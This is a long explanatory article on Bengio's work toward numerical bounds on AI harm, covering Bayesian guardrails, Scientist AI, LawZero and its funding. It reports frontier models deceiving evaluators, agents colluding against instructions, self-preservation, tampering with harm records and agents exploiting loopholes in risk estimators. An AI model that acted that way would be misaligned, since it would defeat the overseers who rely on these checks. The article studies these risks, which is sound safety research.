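# Yoshua Bengio's search for quantitative AI safety guarantees: risk bounds, Scientist AI and LawZero

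## Bengio's change of research direction and the founding of LawZero

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the pioneers of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data that underlies today's AI systems. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Since 2023 he has worked on how to build an AI system for which someone could calculate the probability of serious harm and keep it below a chosen limit. He proposes a system called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

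Bengio says that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, led him to change his research direction. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) writes that motivated reasoning had long led him to play down colleagues' warnings. He wanted to continue work he loved, so he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. After ChatGPT, he concluded that the field was much closer than he had assumed to powerful systems that nobody knows how to control. In *Introducing LawZero*, he dates his new scientific direction to 2023 and attributes it to the speed of progress at private labs. Booth (2025) reports in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* that Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March 2025 to work on AI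 risk more directly.

The programme began in May 2023 with Bengio's blog post *AI Scientists*, which proposed AI that would only form theories and answer questions, leaving every action to people. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, from early 2024, sketched how an AI could reject any action that a plausible theory links to major harm, with assurances that improve as computing power grows. In August 2024 he and several co-authors published a paper with mathematical bounds on the probability that an action causes harm. In February 2025 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, argued against building general-purpose AI agents and offered Scientist AI as the alternative. LawZero launched in June 2025. In July 2026 it released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which a team led by Bengio argues mathematically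 that, under stated conditions, training such a predictor is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

The first version of Bengio's 2023 post relied for safety on keeping the AI from acting in the world at all, which does nothing about the agents other people build. He later revised the post to add a second use for the system, which is to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that someone can stop the action in time. He introduces numerical guarantees as part of this second use.

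### Why passing tests is not enough

Developers mostly check a model's safety by giving it many questions or tasks and looking at the results. In the revised post, Bengio calls these tests "spot checks" and finds two faults with them. A finite set of questions leaves out almost every situation the model will encounter. People also have to judge whether each answer could lead to harm, and they can judge only a limited number.

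A clean test record proves little about how rarely a model will fail. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the bound holds only if the test cases resemble those the model will handle in use.

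That last condition is the weak one because, as Bengio argues in the 2024 post, many theories can fit the same data equally well and still lead to different predictions about cases the data do not cover. For a neural network, these theories are different settings of its internal weights. Ordinary training tends to settle on one of them but does not ensure that it is the right one. A model can therefore pass every test and still give wrong answers with high confidence in a new situation.

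A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Barry notes in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) that frontier models have already deceived their evaluators in controlled experiments. In June 2025 it was fair to question how much weight such experiments deserved. Booth observed that month that nearly all the known cases of AI deception came from contrived set-ups, some of which told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Reports from real use were only starting to appear. By October 2026 Bengio was pointing to agents already on the market that collude with one another against explicit instructions. A failed test is still good evidence of danger, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety, and weaker still if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

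Bengio also wants a quantitative guarantee, meaning a numerical upper limit on the probability of a defined harmful event. Older branches of engineering already use such limits. Aviation regulators, for example, expect airliner makers to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Flying a prototype for that long would take more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts and the ways in which parts can fail together. The result is only as accurate as their model of these failures. If they treat two sensors as independent but both can ice up in the same cloud, the true risk is higher than the calculated one.

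Bengio compares frontier AI with bridges, drugs and nuclear plants, and writes that current training methods allow no quantitative safety guarantee. He has in mind a guarantee that, for any single action in a given context, the probability of major harm stays below a tiny threshold that people choose. Because the threshold applies to each action separately, a limit of one in a million would still allow a system that takes a million actions to cause up to one harmful event on average.

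### Theories, posteriors and guardrails

To get a probability of harm for an action nobody has tried, Bengio turns to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for weighing explanations against evidence. A theory, or hypothesis, is a candidate explanation of the data that assigns probabilities to events. Its prior is the weight it has before anyone looks at the data. In the 2024 post Bengio suggests giving simpler theories more prior weight, for instance in proportion to 2 to the power −*L*, where *L* is the length of the theory when someone writes it out in a formal language. If *L* counts bits, each extra bit halves the weight. The Bayesian posterior is the weight the theory deserves once the data are in:

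P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times how well the theory predicted the data.

Suppose a household robot is about to plug an electric heater into an old extension lead. One theory is that the lead is sound, and the other is that it is damaged inside. The only data are that the lead grew warm the last time someone used it. The numbers in this example are invented.

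| Theory | Prior | Probability of a warm lead | Prior × probability | Posterior | Probability of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead is sound | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.0001 |
| Lead is damaged | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The posterior column comes from dividing 0.09 and 0.08 by their sum, 0.17. One observation has moved the odds from nine to one to nearly even. The estimated risk of fire is the average of the last column, weighted by the posterior probabilities: 0.53 × 0.0001 + 0.47 × 0.02, or about 0.0095, which is just under 1%.

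A guardrail is a check that blocks an action or an answer when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at one in a thousand, the guardrail stops the robot. A system that keeps only the most probable theory would treat the lead as sound, put the risk at one in ten thousand and let the robot go ahead. That theory is the better explanation, but acting on it alone is reckless. This is a small-scale example of Bengio's complaint about current training methods.

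The example is easy because somebody wrote down both theories. A real system would have to consider an unlimited number of them, and nobody can compute the exact posterior. Bengio's plan is amortized inference, which means training a neural network once so that it can quickly approximate probabilities that can't feasibly be computed exactly. The guarantee then depends on the quality of the approximation. Bengio is not very worried about a network that gives weight to a false theory, since this mostly makes the guardrail too cautious. The serious danger is that the network misses a plausible theory. Without the second row of the table, for example, the guardrail would approve the heater with complete confidence.

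The robot is agentic, meaning that it can choose actions in pursuit of goals. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by LawZero's researchers, divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the means of acting) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. The researchers want Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. In an illustration of such a system in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns a probability of 0.05.

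Such a system is closer to being an agent than it looks. In the revised 2023 post, Bengio calls a network that only answers questions an "AI Agent", because a user can ask it how to reach some goal, feed it sensor readings and carry out its answers one after another. Early readers of the post had objected that once a very capable question-answerer exists, turning it into an agent is a small step. "Non-agentic" therefore describes only the trained system, not whatever people connect to it. Bengio has always conceded that keeping people and countries to safe designs is a political problem that no design solves.

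### LawZero

LawZero exists to turn this programme into working software. Its name refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", under which a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. At its launch on 3 June 2025, LawZero said it was responding to evidence that frontier models were developing deception, self-preservation and goals their makers did not intend (LawZero, 2025). Scientist AI, a system without agency, would oversee other developers' agents and help scientists generate hypotheses. In the launch post, Bengio also hopes to use it as a foundation for designing safe agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research.

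Mila incubated LawZero and is now its operating partner. Bengio is co-president and scientific director. The other co-president, Sam Ramadori, is executive director and previously ran the Montreal company BrainBox AI. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. LawZero lists Bengio, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano and the former Rolls-Royce chief John Rose among the board's members. LawZero had just over 15 researchers at its launch. By February 2026 it employed about 30 people and planned to grow past 100.

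LawZero's first money came from philanthropic donations by the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Booth reported nearly $30 million at launch, while Barry, writing in November 2026, gives $40 million, almost certainly in Canadian dollars. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, gives the launch figure as US$30 million, which was worth about 41 million Canadian dollars at the time. A Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size then helped bring the total above US$35 million by late August 2025. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero said would support training and evaluating Scientist AI at scale.

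Government funding is much larger. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's field, safe-by-design AI, as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September the two governments announced funding for LawZero at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. The commitment is for up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), and the "more than $200 million" in Bengio's October letter is consistent with that sum in US dollars. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger international research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

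If LawZero receives the full amount, it will have about seven times its launch funding. Bengio told Booth at the launch that the work would need significant computing power. Booth noted that even ten times the launch funding would be small compared with the roughly $200 billion that the technology giants had spent on AI in the previous year. In the October letter, Bengio mentions a plan to secure billions more.

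The new funding is also slightly at odds with LawZero's founding rationale. LawZero said at its launch that it had chosen the nonprofit form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, but if the full commitment is paid, two governments will be by far its largest funders. In a statement that Riehl quotes, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way of strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different aim from limiting the probability of harm. Bengio seems to regard commercial pressure as the greater threat. When Booth raised the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and opened a for-profit arm in 2019, Bengio replied that he wanted to avoid profit incentives and to bring governments into LawZero's governance. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Barry expects Scientist AI to start as a guardrail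 on other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

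## Bounding the probability that an action causes harm

In the early 2024 post, Bengio asks how an AI system with enough computing power could act safely. It could keep every theory that fits the data reasonably well and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. The correct theory fits the data, so it is among those kept. If it predicts major harm, the system will reject the action without having to know which theory is correct.

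In practice, the system would search for a theory whose posterior weight, multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory, exceeds a threshold. If a theory has a weight of 0.02 and the probability of harm under it is 0.6, the product is 0.012, and the system rejects the action at any threshold below that. The threshold must be very small when many theories share the weight. With a thousand theories that each have a weight of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.5, every product is only 0.0005, although the average probability of harm is 0.5.

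Bengio distinguishes three errors a neural network can make when it approximates the posterior. It can give a good theory slightly the wrong weight, include a spurious theory, or miss a plausible one. Developers can estimate small errors in the weights of theories from the training error and allow a margin for them. Spurious theories mostly make the guardrail too cautious, and developers can remove many of them by sampling theories from the network and checking them against the data.

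The dangerous error is a missing theory. Sampling from the network does not help, because the network almost never produces the missing theory, so training gets no signal that anything is wrong. Bengio therefore wants to sample from a second, more exploratory generator of theories as well. He also wants the system to consider every theory people have already proposed, for instance by reading the whole scientific literature, and to discard those the data contradict. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, published theories get a higher prior probability because the system can describe them by citing them. If this works, the system will miss only theories that people have missed too.

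That is a real gain, but it protects only against hazards someone has thought of. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and nobody published the theory that they destroy ozone until 1974. A system that had read everything in print in 1930 would have found no human theory predicting this damage.

### From a committee to a theorem

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) formalised the cautious rule in theorems. They present their bounds as a possible verifier, the checking component in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. In Bengio's wider programme, Scientist AI is meant to supply the probability estimates.

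They introduce the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, it can approve a harmful action whenever the correct member is in the minority. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate. But real theories are not equally credible, and someone can always invent one that predicts disaster from any given action. The mathematical question is how implausible a theory must be before the committee can safely ignore it.

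In the easier case, observations are independent and come from a source that never changes, like repeated rolls of the same die. Suppose the true theory is on the list and its prior weight is above zero. By a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949, the posterior then concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate, so from some point on the true theory outweighs every rival. After that point, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability must have a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's, because its product is at least as large and its weight is no larger. This is Proposition 3.3 in the version published in 2025.

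Bengio and colleagues do not say how much data is enough, but they show that each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a given rival by a fixed amount on average. The amount is larger when the two theories' predictions differ more. Since nobody knows which theory is true, nobody can check whether it has become more probable than its rivals. The bound is most secure once the true theory has nearly all the weight, but by then a simple average over the theories is nearly right, so the bound is least needed.

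An agent's data are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. If it never tries the action that would distinguish two theories, their relative weights may never settle. Proposition 4.2 gives a weaker guarantee for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

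The proof tracks one divided by the posterior weight on the true theory. When the data come from that theory, this quantity does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. If it were a share price and the chance were higher, buying a share and selling it after a twentyfold rise would make money on average, which is impossible when the price does not rise on average.

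The next step is to decide which theories to keep. Rank them from the heaviest to the lightest, and keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. These theories form what statisticians call a credible set. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is in the set at every moment (Proposition 4.4). The bound follows directly (Proposition 4.5):

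P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) in the credible set

It holds for all actions and all times together, so the designer accepts the risk δ once and not again with every action.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to restart a pump. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product | In the set at α = 0.05? | In the set at α = 0.004? |
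|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes |
| A seal is worn | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| The pressure gauge is stuck | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | No | Yes |

The products add up to an average risk of 1.69%, so a guardrail that compares this average with a 2% threshold lets the system restart the pump.

With α = 0.05, the worn seal stays in the set because 0.08 is more than 5% of 0.98. The stuck gauge drops out because 0.02 is less than 5% of 1. The highest harm probability left in the set is 5%, so that is the bound. With α = 0.004, the stuck gauge stays in and the bound rises to 60%. The guardrail blocks the restart in both cases, but with a threshold of 10% it would block the restart only when α = 0.004.

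The true theory's prior weight and the desired confidence limit the designer's choice of α. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1 and the designer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The theorem then justifies only the 60% bound. Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound, which divides the largest product in the table by the same 0.005. Here it gives 2.4, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

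Even 95% confidence is modest when the harm is a catastrophe. If a system takes 1,000 actions, each with its probability of harm limited to one in a million, the total probability of harm is at most 0.001 plus δ, the probability that the guarantee fails. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so it accounts for nearly all of this bound. A designer who wants a bound near 0.001 needs a δ of about that size and must reduce α in proportion.

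A prior of 0.1 is also very generous. Under the prior in Bengio's post, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, so a serious theory of the world would be far longer. Even for a theory this short, 95% confidence requires an α below 4 × 10⁻³², so the guardrail has to consider theories with almost no weight.

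Data can remove many of these theories. Suppose a rival starts with nearly all the weight and loses a tenth of a bit relative to the true theory with each independent observation. The two have equal weight after about 1,000 observations, and the rival drops out of the set after about 2,000. But no amount of data removes a theory that has agreed with the true one about everything observed so far. An example is the true theory plus a clause saying that restarting this particular pump destroys the city. If nobody has restarted the pump, the new theory fits the record as well as the true theory does. Its relative weight then depends only on the length of the clause, and at this α it stays in the set unless the clause is at least about 104 bits long. In general, the guardrail has to account for any invented disaster that takes no more bits to state than the true theory.

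### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a problem small enough for exact calculation. They used a bandit, an imaginary slot machine, with 10 arms. Each arm has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. A hidden list of the same kind, with 1,024 possibilities, determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which both lists have a one, and each actual reward varies randomly around that average. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates the weights after every pull. It favours arms with high expected rewards.

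The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm. Each pull of the best arm therefore has a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and the agent cannot seek high rewards without a high risk. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which block an arm when its estimated risk exceeds a threshold *C*. If a guardrail blocks every arm, the episode ends.

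| Guardrail's estimate of the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| The risk under the true theory, which a real system could not know | No deaths when *C* is small enough, but a fairly high death rate at *C* = 0.1 |
| The average over the posterior | No deaths at small *C*; at larger *C*, slightly more deaths and somewhat less reward than with the true theory |
| The worst theory in the credible set | Early deaths and little reward when α is near 1; few deaths and little reward when α is near 0; close to the posterior average in between |
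| The theory with the largest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as the credible set with a low α |

The deaths at *C* = 0.1 occur even though the guardrail uses the exact risk. Twenty-five pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The last guardrail in the table uses the result for independent data, although the data here are not independent.

The experiment gives little reason to prefer the credible set to the plain average. However, the test favors the average, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This guarantees that the agent's average risks are right on average. The cautious bound is meant for situations in which the prior gives the truth too little weight, and the experiment doesn't include any.

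The prior weight of the truth is 1/1,024 here, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and with an α above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. Before the first pull, an α low enough for 95% confidence keeps all 1,024 lists in the set. One of them consists entirely of ones, and under that list every arm has its highest possible reward and its highest probability of exploding. As expected, the guardrail blocks almost everything when α is this low. The settings that worked well very probably used an α too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

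In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions, while the researchers compared the bound with the true risk. At large α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer arms. For the most dangerous arm, the bound was usually too low.

LawZero has since moved towards averaging over theories. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses a single posterior estimate of how much an answer would add to the risk, rather than looking for the worst plausible theory.

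### What could make the bound fail

The argument assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that observes a fair coin but considers only two theories, one with a bias towards heads and the other with an equal bias towards tails. The system swings forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum draft, argues that checking whether the true theory is included would require checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem.

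Bengio's answer is to make the list as broad as possible. In the post he represents theories as computer programs of any length, which should cover the truth or at least the best theory a human could conceive. The theorem holds only if the list includes the true theory, so the best human theory is not enough. A longer list also leaves less prior weight for each theory, so the designer must lower α, and the guardrail blocks more. A shorter list would make the guarantee less cautious but might omit the truth. I think of this tradeoff as the central difficulty only in the sense that no setting in the theorem avoids it.

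Overcaution is the first of six open problems that Bengio and colleagues list, and they suggest a mentor as a possible remedy. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among its most credible models of the world but can defer to a mentor, such as a human. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to achieve much more than the agent's own worst-case plan would. When the mentor safely does something the agent would have avoided, the models that predicted disaster lose weight. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time and that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Their proof assumes that one of the agent's models is true, and the agent's decisions cannot in general be computed.

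Three more of the open problems concern how much computation the method needs. The bandit has only 1,024 theories, so a program can check them all. For a realistic system, the authors propose estimating the posterior with amortized inference. To find a cautious theory quickly, they suggest sampling that increasingly favours high-scoring theories. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so they also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, much as a person imagines one specific way a plan could go wrong. They concede that the credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. As an alternative to searching for a dangerous theory, the early 2024 post also mentions proving mathematically that none exists.

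In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio stresses that the estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computing power alone. Safety could therefore improve as computers do. However, more computing power does not help if the exact posterior gives the truth too little weight.

Someone also has to define harm. Labeling enough examples by hand would be impractical, so Bengio wants the system to read a description of harm in ordinary language and give weight to every plausible interpretation. This protects against a confident misreading, but it also gives the guardrail more reasons to block an action.

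A faulty record of harm is harder to deal with. Suppose a factory's accident log is the system's only evidence of injuries. The harm variable could mean that someone was injured under one theory and that the log shows an injury under another. Both theories fit the data equally well while the log is accurate. If a supervisor deletes an entry, the second fits better even though the first has the right meaning, and more data from the same log will not correct this.

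Bengio and colleagues partly address this by counting tampering with the record as harm. Before any tampering occurs, the theory with the right meaning has lost no weight to the other. With a small enough α, it is still in the credible set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt. This protection depends on stopping every first attempt, and it does not help if the record was inaccurate from the start.

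The last open problem is error in the network that estimates the risk. In the post, Bengio proposes adding margins based on the measured error and sampling further when a decision looks difficult. These remedies suit random errors, but an agent that proposes actions may learn to find cases where the network underestimates the risk. If the network wrongly passes one dangerous action in a thousand, an agent that tries a thousand independent dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio asks how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit such loopholes, but does not answer.

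## How Scientist AI is meant to work, and the argument that training it is safe

Scientist AI is meant to supply the theories and probabilities that the 2024 bounds take as given. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues divide it into two parts. A world model proposes theories of what causes what and weights them by their Bayesian posterior probabilities. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability of that answer averaged over the theories.

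Scientist AI separates its world model from its inference machine because describing how a world works usually takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play, and even strong play takes a large neural network. Once a program has the rules, it can generate as many practice games as its computing budget allows. Bengio wants to train the inference machine similarly, largely on examples that the world model generates.

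This is also why Bengio expects more computing power to keep bringing the system closer to the exact posterior, whereas a network that imitates human text is limited by its supply of text. When a question is consistent, the posterior probability is the only answer that scores best in training. When a question asks what would follow from a contradiction, every answer scores equally well, so the network could return anything. The researchers want the system to reject such questions, because a network free to choose any answer could choose one that influences people.

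The design keeps intelligence, one of the three components of agency, and limits the other two, affordances and goal-directedness. The system's only affordance is to output a number, and the prior and the data determine what that number should be. Bengio and his colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to predict as well as possible has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its training counted one class double. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot store a plan in one answer and resume it in the next. However, a fixed tendency in the network's weights does not depend on memory, which is the main reason a separate argument about training is necessary.

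### From a press release to an answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reorganises this design. The inference machine becomes the Predictor, and an Explainer takes over proposing explanations. Contextualization prepares the data before training, and a guardrail checks answers before they are released.

Suppose a company states in a press release that its new drug is safe for people with kidney disease. Contextualization turns this sentence into a record that the company made the claim, with the source, place and date. The record is true even if the drug is dangerous. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements are still stated as facts, so nearly all ordinary text becomes a record of who said what. The Predictor learns to explain why the company wrote the press release, whereas a language model learns to continue it as the company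 would.

The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. One of these statements must be the claim itself, that the drug is safe for these patients. This rule makes the network estimate the truth of claims even in fields where the data contain almost no verified facts. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being safe before any evidence is considered, and the company would issue the release with probability 95% if the drug were safe and 80% if it were not. The release then raises the probability of safety only to 54%. If blood tests also show signs of kidney damage, and such results are ten times as likely with an unsafe drug, the probability drops to about 11%.

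The Predictor can return this figure directly or work it out with the Explainer's help. Suppose the Explainer proposes that the drug builds up in these patients' blood. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.8, and estimates a 2% chance that the drug is safe if the statement is true and a 45% chance if it is false. The average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.45, which is again about 11%. Training penalises inconsistencies between such estimates, and users can inspect the intermediate statement. In *The Scientist AI*, where the two parts are a generator and an estimator, LawZero's researchers accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading arguments and require only the estimator to be neutral.

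Before the system releases the 11%, the guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. For a doctor choosing a treatment, the answer might reduce the risk of serious harm from 1% to 0.6%, so the system releases it. In a public chatbot, the same answer might lead frightened patients to stop their medicine overnight and raise the risk from 1% to 3%. That is an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system withholds the answer.

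This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which isn't true for the doctor, because silence keeps the patient on a drug that is probably unsafe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

The paper also sets requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm, and some data are hard to classify. A hospital's table of blood results could be treated as measurements or as claims by the hospital, which may have made mistakes or altered the figures. Bengio and his colleagues treat a source as a claim unless there is good reason not to. That limits the damage from false data but leaves the Predictor with few facts on which to base everything else.

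Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, have questioned whether such a system could learn causes. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* contends that nobody can deduce the correct causal model from data without making causal assumptions or acting on the world. One commenter agreed but thought suitable assumptions were easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. A reply said this would make the system an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. I find the commenter more persuasive, since the training data would include the results of experiments people have already done. The 2026 design also requires causes to come before effects, and it keeps both of two causal theories when the data cannot distinguish between them.

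### What training may not reward

Consequence invariance requires that training never reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. If developers rewarded the drug Predictor whenever patients recovered, it could learn to give whatever number led doctors to act well, even if that number was wrong.

The requirement also covers how developers select between versions of a Predictor saved during training. If they deployed every version and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true, this would favor a version that makes its own forecasts come true. Developers must therefore choose using only the fixed training data. They also may not reward a Predictor for the effects they expect it to have.

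The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability. Developers can also record what happens after deployment and add it to the data for a later model. But the rule against selecting for consequences is harder to follow than it looks, because a company breaks it by dropping whichever version its customers dislike, even if nothing in its training code refers to customers.

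Mathematically, the requirement is a symmetry. Training must work in exactly the same way if two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails on an untossed coin, are swapped throughout. Bengio and his colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. In their example, a counter moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects its chances of moving each way. A symmetric Predictor cannot draw the counter towards position 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It can still draw the counter towards 0, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. The symmetry therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. It is also hard to verify from a model's behaviour, and its exact relation to the plain-language rule is still an open question.

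### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Consequence invariance removes a reason for training to produce a dangerous Predictor, but training could still produce one by accident. Theorem 5.26 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of this accident at every step of training:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. These odds come from the exact posterior, so the definition excludes any hazard that the posterior fails to capture.

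The definition of R_shell groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. The bands matter because a typical random network is harmless only because it has no knowledge, and training moves towards networks with a great deal of it. The fair comparison is therefore between dangerous Predictors and harmless ones with the same loss. C_bad limits the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

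Nobody has measured either factor, so these values are only illustrations:

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 1,000 | One in a billion |
| One in a million | 1,000 | One in a thousand |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 1, so no information |
| One in a hundred | 500 | 5, so no information |

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the original fraction, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit. This holds even if training always produces a dangerous Predictor, but C_bad is then at least 1/R_shell, which makes the limit 1 or more. The case for safety therefore depends on how large C_bad and R_shell are, and Bengio and his colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They present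 their reasons for expecting both to be small as remarks, and reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their stated definitions and requirements.

The paper illustrates R_shell with a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a thousand in some band cannot recognise slow emotional manipulation, it may make all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would then be at least 0.001. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper presents the calculation only as an illustration, but the example is persuasive mostly because it assumes independence.

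Appendix B gives a geometric argument instead. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for every question. Only some of these dimensions matter for a given harm, and a dangerous Predictor must have an unusually large share of its total squared error in them. The paper proves that such Predictors are exponentially rare if the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction.

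How rare dangerous Predictors are depends on how large the share must be to cause harm. With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, the average share is 1%. If a Predictor is dangerous only when the share reaches 50%, the formula puts the dangerous fraction below e^−807,000. If 2% is enough, the limit is about e^−1,957. Three corrections raise these limits: the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, any bias in the random starting networks, and any accidental clues in the training process that point towards dangerous Predictors. According to the paper, the first and third should grow no faster than in proportion to the number of dimensions that matter. If the corrections add 10,000 to the exponent, the first limit is still minute, but the second rises above 1 and no longer constrains the fraction. The paper gives no value for the threshold share.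 It also includes the caveat that Predictors with harmful errors could be far more common if such errors lie in directions along which networks of similar loss vary easily.

The exact posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks can accumulate. With a threshold of 0.1 in log-odds, a hundred answers that each add 0.09 would all pass. If the increases add up, they turn a risk of one in a million into nearly one in a hundred. The paper assumes that this does not happen, or that developers will check for it. If the assumption is false, Predictors very close to the posterior are probably dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1.

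Appendix A gives a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. But this doesn't guarantee that the Predictor is safe at any point before it converges, and real training always stops before convergence.

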